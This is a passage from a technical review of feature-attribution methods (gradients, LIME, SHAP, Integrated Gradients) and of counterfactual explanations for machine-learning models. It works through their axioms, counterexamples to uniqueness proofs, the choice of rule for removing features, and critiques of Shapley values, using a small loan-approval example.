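# Evaluating Feature-Importance and Counterfactual Explanations Against Their Formal Desiderata

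## Feature-importance and counterfactual explanations, and the properties asked of them

Feature-importance and counterfactual explanations each explain a single output of a machine-learning model. A feature-importance explanation, or feature attribution, gives each input feature (such as an income, a word or a pixel) a number for its contribution to that output. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, usually close to the original, that receives a different decision. For a rejected loan applicant, it might be the same applicant with a higher income, whom the model would have accepted. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, many counterfactual methods, and long lists of properties that a good explanation should have. Proofs, automatic scores and experiments with people can each test some of those properties.

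Feature-importance and counterfactual explanations are usually produced after a model has been built. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". A scoring rule with five weights can be understood without a separate explanation, but larger models need one. Even the toy neural network in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which had two layers of 20 neurons, had 941 weights. People call such a system a black-box model because they can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot read its reasoning directly. Explaining it afterwards lets a developer keep its accuracy and a lender explain a decision without publishing trade secrets.

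The other motive for explanations is that a model can be accurate for bad reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. Their explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation methods by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), repeats a standing objection to explaining opaque models, which is that it may be better to use a directly readable model if it performs about as well, especially when the stakes are high.

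### What the methods compute

The oldest method in common use takes the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defines the explanation of a two-class decision as the gradient of the model's probability at the input. The sign shows whether a small increase in the feature raises or lowers the probability, and the size shows by how much. The same idea gives a saliency map when applied to images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, whose weights show which pixels matter. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels.

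A gradient describes a function only near the point where it is computed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable function that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the variable accounts for the whole rise.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, looks at a somewhat wider neighbourhood. It describes the input by components a person can recognise, such as the presence or absence of a word or an image patch. It then switches random subsets of them off, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple model $g$ to the results, giving more weight to samples near the original. Formally, LIME picks

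$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\; L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),$$

where $f$ is the black-box model, $L$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near the input, $\pi_x$ supplies the weights, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. With a linear $g$ and a cap on the number of words, the explanation is a short list of words with weights.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee, borrows its answer from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how players should divide what they earn together. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the sum to divide. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the output when only the features in $S$ are "present". The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

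$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So the value is the average change from adding feature $i$ when the features are added one at a time in random order.

Shapley values depend on how absent features are represented. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the present features, but this is hard to compute, and their approximations often treat the features as independent. A simpler convention gives absent features the values of a fixed reference input, often called the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that these conventions lead to different Shapley values when features are correlated. They also argue that every attribution method makes such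 assumptions, and that anyone who publishes an attribution should publish its assumptions too.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, repairs the gradient by collecting slopes along the whole straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated Gradients needs 20 to 300 calls to the network, whereas an exact Shapley computation has to consider every subset of features, which is infeasible even for the 10,000 pixels of a 100-by-100 image. The two methods can also give different results. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients credits the output entirely to $x_1$, the smaller value, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference between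 the two results "somewhat subjective".

Counterfactual methods search where these methods score. Wachter and colleagues hold the model fixed and look for the input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

The squared term measures how far the new output is from the desired output $y'$, and $d$ measures how far the new input is from the old one. The search starts with some $\lambda$ and raises it until the output is close enough to $y'$. The suggested default for $d$ adds up the absolute changes in all features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (its typical distance from the median in the data). A given change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot between people, and the sum tends to favour solutions that leave most features unchanged.

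The choice of distance affects which counterfactual the search returns. Wachter and colleagues trained a toy network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, and asked what changes would bring a student to an average score. With plain squared distance, the search gave one Black student a race value of −0.3, although the variable is meaningful only at 0 (white) and 1 (Black). When they restricted race to those two values, the search changed the student's race to white and raised the grade-point average from 3.3 to an absurd 5.3, while the exam score moved only from 28 to 28.9. When the distance also accounted for the features' different spreads, the search returned a grade-point average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4, still with race changed. The change in race is evidence that the model's treatment of the student depends on race. A counterfactual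 that left race unchanged would not show that the model ignores it, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the things a decision depends on.

Wachter and colleagues intended such statements to help a person understand why a decision was made, contest it if it is adverse, and see what to change to get a better result from the current model in future. None of these purposes requires the person to know how the model works internally.

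### One refusal, explained by each method

The methods give different results in a small example. A lender's model approves a loan (output 1) if income is at least 40 and debt is at most 10, both in thousands of pounds; otherwise it refuses (output 0). The applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 15. The reference input is an approved customer with an income of 50 and a debt of 5.

The gradient is zero for both features because small changes to an income of 30 or a debt of 15 do not change the refusal. Baehrens and colleagues note that their explanation vector is zero wherever the model is flat.

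For the Shapley values, start from the approved customer and substitute the applicant's figures one at a time. If income goes first, the input becomes (30, 5) and the output drops from 1 to 0; putting in the debt of 15 then changes nothing. If debt goes first, the input becomes (50, 15), the output drops at once, and income makes no further difference. Each feature therefore scores −1 in one ordering and 0 in the other:

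$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\phi_{\text{debt}}=\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12(0)=-\tfrac12.$$

The two values sum to −1, the applicant's output minus the reference output.

LIME's attributions depend on its weights. Suppose we weight the same four combinations of figures by nearness to the applicant, with 1 for the applicant, 1/2 for each combination with one figure replaced, and 1/4 for the approved customer. With no penalty for complexity, the best-fitting linear model gives income and debt −1/3 each and predicts −1/9 for the applicant instead of 0. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make LIME's regression produce Shapley values. They put infinite weight on the applicant and the approved customer, which forces the linear model to be exact for both and returns the attributions to −1/2 each.

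Integrated Gradients does not strictly apply, because it assumes a continuous function and the output jumps. If steep ramps centred on the two limits replace the jumps, each feature gets about −1/2, because the straight line from (50, 5) to (30, 15) crosses both limits at its midpoint. If the approved customer instead has an income of 60, the line crosses the debt limit first, so debt gets about −1 and income about 0, while the Shapley values do not change.

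Changing income or debt alone would not reverse the refusal, because every approved input has an income of at least 40 and a debt of at most 10, while this one has an income of 30 and a debt of 15. The nearest counterfactual is therefore (40, 10), whatever positive weights the distance puts on the two features.

The two kinds of explanation thus give different information about the same decision. The score of −1/2 for income does not mean that a higher income would recover half of anything. Nor does it measure how far the applicant fell short, since someone with an income of 39 and a debt of 11 gets the same pair of scores. The counterfactual does give the distances, 10 and 5, but not how much each feature contributed to the decision.

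### The desiderata and their origins

Most of the formal requirements for attributions come from game theory and the economics of cost sharing. Splitting an output among features is mathematically the same problem as splitting a project's bill among its users, so the same fairness conditions apply: the shares should add up to the total, a participant who makes no difference should pay nothing, and interchangeable participants should pay the same amount. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to such axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution from a badly behaved model, or from an artefact of feeding the model distorted data. Several sets of axioms are each satisfied by only one method, although Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others had found counterexamples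 to the original uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients.

The demands on counterfactuals come more from law and philosophy. Wachter and colleagues wrote with the European Union's data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation, in mind. In their reading, it contains no binding right to an explanation and gives little support to any of their three purposes for explanations, and they proposed counterfactuals as explanations that lenders and others could offer without being required to. The demand that a counterfactual be close to the facts comes from philosophers such as David Lewis, who analysed "if that had been so" by considering the nearest possible world in which it is so.

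Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveys social-science research on what people want when they ask why. It finds that explanations are contrastive ("why this and not that?"), that people select a few causes and rarely expect the full set, and that explaining is a social act fitted to what the listener already believes. In *Explainable AI*, Miller and colleagues (2017) add that a contrastive question is often easier to answer because the answer need only cover the difference between two cases. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) see contrastive explanations as a promising way to explain decisions to the people they affect. They also cite the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that causal explanation is always contrastive and thinks older theories could account for it if it were.

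Engineers added practical requirements. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted an explainer to work on any model, produce explanations its audience can understand, and be faithful to the model at least near the case being explained. They did not require faithfulness everywhere because an explanation that achieved it would often have to be the model itself.

The table states the main properties in words and lists what each mainly concerns. Authors name these properties differently. Many use "stability" for what the table calls robustness, as Dembinsky and colleagues record, and several treat agreement between models trained on the same data as part of "consistency". In this report, "robustness" refers to changes in the input and "stability under retraining" to changes in the model.

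| Property | What it asks | Chiefly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature attributions** | | |
| Faithfulness | The explanation accurately reflects what the model does | Model |
| Completeness | The scores sum to the output minus the reference output | Model |
| Sensitivity | A feature that alone changes the output gets a non-zero score; one the model ignores gets zero | Model |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. If ignored features also get zero, then in a model that adds up separate functions of single features, each score depends on that feature's function alone | Model |
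| Implementation invariance | Two models with identical outputs get identical attributions | Model |
| Comprehensiveness | Support for the output falls far when one removes the features named as important | Model |
| Sufficiency | The output survives when one keeps only those features | Model |
| **Counterfactuals** | | |
| Validity | The changed input really receives the desired decision | Model |
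| Proximity and sparsity | The changed input lies near the original and differs in few features | User |
| Plausibility | The changed input fits the distribution of real cases | World |
| Causality | The changes respect known causal relations between features | World |
| Actionability | Only things the person can change have changed | User |
| Diversity | A set of counterfactuals offers different routes | User |
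| **Both** | | |
| Robustness | A small change of input produces only a small change of explanation | Model and method |
| Stability under retraining | The explanation stays much the same when one trains the model again | Model and method |
| Brevity | The explanation is short enough to take in | User |
| Agreement with expectations | The explanation resembles what a person would have given | User |

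The last column matters because the properties need different kinds of evidence. Anyone who can query the lender's model can confirm that (40, 10) gets approval. Checking whether customers with those figures exist requires data on the population, and checking whether this applicant can reduce their debt by 5,000 pounds requires information about the applicant. Attributions can be misread in a similar way. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attributions measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that they support conclusions about the effect of intervening on a feature only under assumptions that authors seldom state.

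A convincing explanation is easy to mistake for a faithful one, so *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) treats being convincing and being faithful as separate properties. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with heatmaps over a photograph of a bird. If the highlighted region looks wrong, a viewer cannot tell whether the model relied on the wrong region or the explanation misrepresented a sound model. A heatmap that looks sensible can also be a flawed explanation of a flawed model.

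Some of these properties conflict. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), in *counterfactuals*, observe that sparse counterfactuals tend to be near the original input, but an input very near the original also tends to keep its original output, which threatens validity. Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, describe another conflict, in which the closest counterfactual tends to lie at the edge of the approved region, while a case typical of approved customers usually lies well inside it. The point (40, 10), for example, lies on both limits. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that requiring actionability can leave no counterfactual to report. If the applicant cannot reduce the debt, there is no actionable counterfactual for this model.

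### How many ways there are to check

Dembinsky and colleagues set out to collect every automatic measure of explanation quality, excluding experiments with people. They went through 1,459 papers, read 866 in full and kept 362 that proposed a measure or a variant of one. After merging measures that worked alike, they still had 41 groups.

Dembinsky and colleagues sort the groups under seven desiderata. Two concern how people take in the explanation: brevity and agreement with human expectations. They call the latter "plausibility", which in counterfactual research means fit with real data. The other five are technical: faithfulness, robustness, whether the method can explain every case, whether repeated runs give the same explanation, and how much computation the method needs. Earlier lists had between three and twelve desiderata. Dembinsky and colleagues do not require different models trained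 on the same data to receive the same explanation, since such models can reach the same predictions for different reasons.

Faithfulness is the direct target of 18 of the 41 groups and a partial target of 3 more, while only one group addresses computational efficiency. Comparison with a known right answer has the most papers (119), followed by removing or altering features in order of their supposed importance (75) and measuring the explanation's size (51). The median group has 5 papers, and eight groups have only one. The groups also differ in what the tester needs: 13 need only the explanation and the input, 13 also need the model's outputs or internal activations, 7 involve altering the input, 6 involve altering the model, and 2 work only with specially prepared data or models.

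Despite the number of measures, there is no agreed standard. Few measures have a threshold that separates good explanations from poor ones, and Dembinsky and colleagues advise comparison with random or naive explanations instead. Even for faithfulness, the most studied property, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that different definitions can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For counterfactuals, *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds no clear guidelines on which measures to use beyond a check of validity. Many counterfactual methods also optimise proximity or plausibility during the search, so a high score on the same measure afterwards shows that the search worked but is weak evidence that the explanation is good.

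## Axioms for feature attributions and the counterexamples to them

If a few properties are plainly desirable and only one attribution formula has them all, we can choose that formula without running an experiment or agreeing on a measure or threshold. Theorems proving such uniqueness are a large part of the case for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Later authors have closed gaps in several of the published theorems. The harder problem is that all of the theorems assume a definition of an absent feature, and the choice of definition can change the scores a great deal.

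### Shapley's axioms

As before, let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, and $F$ the set of all features. Shapley's axioms for the scores $\phi_i$ are:

- Completeness: the scores sum to $v(F)-v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i=\phi_j$.
- Zero credit: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i=0$.
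- Additivity: the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores for each.

Only Shapley's formula satisfies all four. Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which starts with a value function that equals $c$ when every member of a group of features $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside $T$ change nothing, so they get zero. The members of $T$ are interchangeable and their scores must sum to $c$, so each gets $c/|T|$. Every value function is a sum of such functions plus a constant, so additivity fixes its scores.

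The product $x_1x_2$ is one of these building blocks if the input is (1, 1) and absent features take the value 0. The output is 1 only when both features are present, so each gets 1/2.

### The missing axiom in the SHAP theorem

Lundberg and Lee replaced additivity with a condition that compares two models. They require three properties of explanations of the form $g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Local accuracy, a form of completeness, requires $g$ to equal the model's output for the input being explained. Missingness requires $\phi_i$ to be zero for any feature that the input already lacks. Consistency requires that if adding feature $i$ raises a new model's output by at least as much as the old model's, whichever other features are present, then $\phi_i$ must not be lower for the new model. According to their theorem, only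 Shapley values have all three properties.

Peyton Young had proved a similar theorem in 1985 with symmetry as a further condition. Lundberg and Lee argued that symmetry was redundant because it followed from consistency, but van Batenburg showed in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) that it does not. Suppose a model with two features outputs 0 with neither feature, 1 with either alone and 3 with both. One attribution method removes the features in a fixed order and credits each with the drop in output that its removal causes. Removing feature 1 takes the output from 3 to 1, and then removing feature 2 takes it from 1 to 0, so the credits are 2 and 1. They add up to 3. They are also consistent, because each credit is one of the feature's contributions and cannot fall when all of those contributions rise. But they violate symmetry, because the two features are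 interchangeable and should get equal credit. Shapley values give them 1.5 each.

Van Batenburg restores the symmetry property and proves the corrected theorem. Without symmetry, the three properties allow a method whose scores depend on an arbitrary ordering of the features. The formula in Lundberg and Lee's theorem also needs correcting, because its scores can fail to add up when the input lacks some features. The corrected theorem applies the standard Shapley formula only to the features that are present. Sarpong and Commey still state the uncorrected theorem. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, cite the uniqueness of Shapley values as "strong theoretical justification" for their faithfulness, a much stronger claim than any of these theorems supports.

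### Integrated Gradients and its corrections

Sundararajan and colleagues began with two requirements. The first is that any feature that alone changes the output must get a non-zero score. Gradients fail this requirement where the function is flat. The second, implementation invariance, is that two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output score backwards through a network's layers, fail this requirement because they replace slopes with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold in general.

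To these they added completeness, linearity, zero credit for a feature the function ignores, and symmetry. They then argued for Integrated Gradients in two steps. A path method moves from the reference to the input along some curve $\gamma$ and credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes:

$$A_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\,dt.$$

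"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" claimed that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, completeness and linearity and give zero credit to features the model ignores. It also claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Both claims are false as stated.

The claim about path methods came from a theorem on cost sharing by Eric Friedman. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that in Friedman's setting costs never fall as demand rises, and nobody pays a negative share. Neither restriction holds for neural networks. Friedman's theorem covers only paths along which no feature reverses direction, but without the two restrictions, methods that use paths that double back also satisfy the axioms. For example, suppose $f=x_1x_2$, the reference is (0, 0) and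 the input is (1/2, 1). A path that raises $x_1$ to 1, then raises $x_2$ to 1, then lowers $x_1$ to 1/2 gives −1/2 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. The scores sum correctly to 1/2, but the score for $x_1$ is negative even though raising $x_1$ never lowers the output. Integrated Gradients gives 1/4 to each feature.

Lundstrom and colleagues rule out such cases with an extra axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It says that if no feature lowers the output as it moves from its reference value to its actual value, no score may be negative. The theorem then holds, but it allows averages over many paths as well as single paths. Shapley values with a fixed reference are one such average, taken over all the paths that switch features one at a time.

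The claim about symmetry failed for a different reason. The axiom applies only when two interchangeable features have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, built a path method that follows the straight line in those cases and bends elsewhere. They call the example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rule out such methods by requiring that scores stay the same when a feature changes units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This forces the path to keep the same shape for all inputs and references, and symmetry then makes it straight.

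Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also give other sets of axioms that single out Integrated Gradients, and an example where it differs from Shapley values. For $f=x_1^{100}x_2$ with reference (0, 0) and input (2, 2), the output is $2^{101}$. Shapley values split this equally because the product is zero if either feature is absent, whereas Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of it to $x_1$, in proportion to the exponents. They consider the Integrated Gradients split more equitable for this function, but they doubt that any one method is best and suggest using the less common axioms to decide which method suits which context.

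### Conditional and independent removal

A trained model normally needs a value for every feature, so computing attributions requires a rule for what to feed it when a feature is "absent". The SHAP theorem holds for any such rule. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) includes the rule in its uniqueness claim, stating that SHAP is the only consistent and locally accurate method that respects missingness "and uses conditional dependence to measure missingness". Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, observe that Shapley values in practice come from several rules that give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

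Two rules matter most. Conditional removal averages the model's output over the cases that share the present features' values:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Independent removal keeps the present features as they are and draws the absent ones from the data without regard to them:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. The two rules agree when the features are independent.

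These ways of removing a feature can give different results when one feature duplicates another. Let $f=x_1$, and let $x_2$ be an exact copy of $x_1$ that the model never uses. Each is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and we want to explain the output 1 at the input (1, 1). With neither feature known, the average output is 1/2. Under conditional removal, knowing that either feature is 1 raises the average to 1, since the two always agree. Under independent removal, $x_1$ is drawn without regard to $x_2$, so knowing that $x_2=1$ leaves the average at 1/2. The table also includes a fixed reference of (0, 0).

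| Removal rule | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Independent | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Fixed reference (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three rows satisfy Shapley's axioms, because those axioms concern $v$ and not the model. Under conditional removal, a feature the model ignores can get a nonzero score. Therefore, in a model that adds up separate functions of single features, a feature's score may depend on more than its own function. Duplicating a feature also dilutes its credit. If the data held ten identical columns, each would get 1/20, even though the model reads only one of them.

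Independent removal gives no credit to features the model ignores, but its scores can depend on inputs that never occur. Computing $v(\{2\})$ requires running the model on (0, 1), which is such an input. Suppose another model agrees with $f$ everywhere except at (0, 1), where it outputs 10. The two models give the same output on every real case, but $v(\{2\})$ is now 5.5, and the scores at (1, 1) become −2 for $x_1$ and 2.5 for $x_2$. Conditional removal still gives 1/4 each. Sundararajan and colleagues had already suspected that Shapley values would produce artefacts when computing them involves feature combinations unlike anything in the training data. The same concern applies to scores that test an explanation by removing features.

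Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat the choice as a causal question. They argue that removing a feature means intervening on one of the model's inputs, which leaves the others unchanged, so they favour independent removal. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, interpret the scores as contrasts between the input and a chosen distribution of reference cases. In the example, the reference (0, 0) gives scores of 1 and 0, while the reference (1, 1) gives 0 and 0 because nothing has changed. These average to 1/2 and 0, the independent-removal result. Sundararajan and Najmi propose using a single reference, a method they call Baseline Shapley, and prove a uniqueness result for it.

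The right removal rule depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose a lender's model uses postcodes but not ethnicity, and the two are strongly correlated. Conditional removal can give ethnicity a large score, which helps an auditor looking for proxies but is false as a description of the model's inputs. Independent removal describes the inputs correctly but does not reveal the proxy. Users often do not know which rule produced their scores. SHAP's definition uses conditional removal, but Sarpong and Commey report that KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, uses independent removal by default, while the version for decision trees offers both rules.

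### Whether the game fits the question

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) conclude that Shapley values generally fail as measures of feature importance. Their mathematical argument is that treating feature importance as a cooperative game introduces properties that nobody would expect of an explanation. They also compare Shapley explanations with established accounts of what people expect when they ask for an explanation, and find a mismatch between the game and its proposed uses. They would use Shapley values only in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

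The additive form of the scores is one source of the mismatch. With reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the product $x_1x_2$ and the average $(x_1+x_2)/2$ both give Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2. Yet when only one feature equals 1, the average is 1/2 and the product is 0. A person therefore cannot learn from the scores what would happen if one feature changed, just as the refused borrower could not learn from two scores of −1/2 that both income and debt had to change.

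Additivity is reasonable when players divide money from two separate games, since each player can keep both payments. It is less obvious why the explanation of two models added together should be the sum of their explanations. Yet the uniqueness proof needs additivity, or a substitute such as consistency, to extend the result from simple value functions to all others.

### Irrelevant features with the largest scores

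The problem with the duplicated feature arises because it is correlated with another, but a different line of criticism doesn't depend on correlation. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with explanations from formal logic. For a given input, a set of features is sufficient if the model assigns the same class to every input that shares those features' values. The set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. This definition of a sufficient set is an all-or-nothing version of the sufficiency property.

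In the loan example, an income of 30 guarantees refusal whatever the debt, and a debt of 15 guarantees refusal whatever the income. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {income} and {debt}, so both features are relevant.

A feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that can reverse the decision when they change. The irrelevant features are therefore the ones that no minimal counterfactual changes.

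In one of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples, the output equals $x_2$ if $x_1=1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1=0$. At the input (1, 0, 1) the output is 0. The only minimal set of fixed values that guarantees this output is $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. But if all eight inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8. The score for $x_3$ is nonzero because the Shapley calculation includes cases in which $x_1$ is not fixed and could be 0.

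An irrelevant feature can even rank first. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a decision tree on four binary features. It outputs 1 when $x_1=0$ and exactly one of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ is 1; otherwise it outputs 0. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0, and it stays 0 whatever $x_1$ is, as long as $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are all 0. If any one of those three is free, setting it to 1 changes the output. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore $\{x_2,x_3,x_4\}$, so $x_1$ is irrelevant.

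For the Shapley value of $x_1$, again take all inputs as equally likely. Only 3 of the 16 inputs give output 1, and all of them have $x_1=0$. Adding $x_1=0$ to the empty set therefore doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, a gain of 3/16. Adding it to any one of the other features raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2, and so does adding it to any two of them. Adding it to all three changes nothing. The empty set has weight 1/4 in Shapley's formula and each of the six middle sets has weight 1/12, so

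$$\phi_1=\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{3}{16}+6\cdot\tfrac1{12}\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac{11}{64}\approx 0.1719.$$

The other three features get about −0.1198 each, so the irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value. Because the features are independent here, conditional and independent removal give the same scores, so switching between them does not help.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked every non-constant function of four such features at every input: 65,534 functions and 1,048,544 pairs of function and input.

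| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score | 65,320 (99.67%) | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in absolute score | 40,448 (61.72%) | 105,184 |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 7,800 (11.90%) | 43,008 |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score | 1,248 (1.90%) | 1,664 |

The percentages for functions overstate how common the problem is for a single explanation, since a function counts if it fails at any of its 16 inputs. The most striking failure, ranking an irrelevant feature first, occurs in about 0.16% of function-input pairs. Randomly chosen tables of zeros and ones are also poor substitutes for trained models. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that functions with these problems exist for any number of features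 above two or three, depending on the problem. The problems are therefore not limited to tiny examples, though the proof doesn't show how often they occur in models in use.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* also reports a more practical finding. For classifiers whose exact Shapley values the authors could compute, the SHAP software's ranking of the features almost never matched the exact ranking. This is an approximation error, so better axioms would not fix it.

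### Corrected scores, and the choice of standard

One reply is to keep Shapley's formula and change the value function. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) does this and proposes a new definition of SHAP scores. To see how such a correction can work, let $v(S)$ be 1 if the features in $S$ are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. If adding feature $i$ makes a set sufficient, the enlarged set contains a minimal sufficient set that includes $i$, so $i$ is relevant. An irrelevant feature therefore never changes $v$ and gets zero, and every relevant feature gets a positive score. In the four-feature example, $x_1$ gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each.

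The correction has drawbacks. The scores now sum to 1 however large the model's output is, so they describe what guarantees the class and no longer divide up a quantity. They are also no longer linear in the model, because the sufficient sets for two models do not determine those for their sum. And they are harder to compute. Ordinary Shapley values have fast, exact algorithms for a family of logical circuits that includes decision trees with yes-or-no features. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that no version that respects relevance will have a fast algorithm for the whole family unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. Their own alternative measure is computed from a list of all the minimal sufficient sets, which is difficult to produce for a complex model.

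The other reply is that relevance may not be the right test. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets as two equally valid standards, even for a trivial model. On this account, Shapley values average a feature's importance over a neighbourhood of the input, while minimal sufficient sets contain the features the model uses on that input in isolation. The positive score for $x_1$ in the four-feature example makes sense as an average because learning that $x_1=0$ makes an output of 1 more likely, even though the output here is 0.

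Marques-Silva and Huang reject a defence based on the sign of the score, because $x_1$ plays no part in producing the 0 or in changing it. They are right about this input, and ranking features by absolute score would mislead a user who wants to know what decided this case. But this does not make Shapley values wrong as averages. Marques-Silva and Huang call them "fundamentally flawed" for explanation in general, which assumes that the only purpose of explanation is to find out what decided a particular case.

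Whether a feature is relevant also depends on which inputs one counts as possible. In the model $f=x_1$, where $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, $x_2$ is irrelevant if one counts all four combinations of 0 and 1. If one counts only the inputs that can occur, (0, 0) and (1, 1), then fixing $x_2=1$ guarantees the output just as well as fixing $x_1=1$. The set $\{x_2\}$ is then a minimal sufficient set, so $x_2$ is relevant even though the model does not use it.

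## Proofs that desired properties conflict

Nearly every set of axioms for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients includes completeness and some form of linearity. Together, these seemingly harmless properties prevent people from using the scores to answer some of the questions they most want to ask. Other pairs of desirable properties are also incompatible. A proof of such a conflict is more general than a counterexample to one method, because it covers every method that has the properties, including ones not yet invented.

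### Complete and linear scores as evidence about local behaviour

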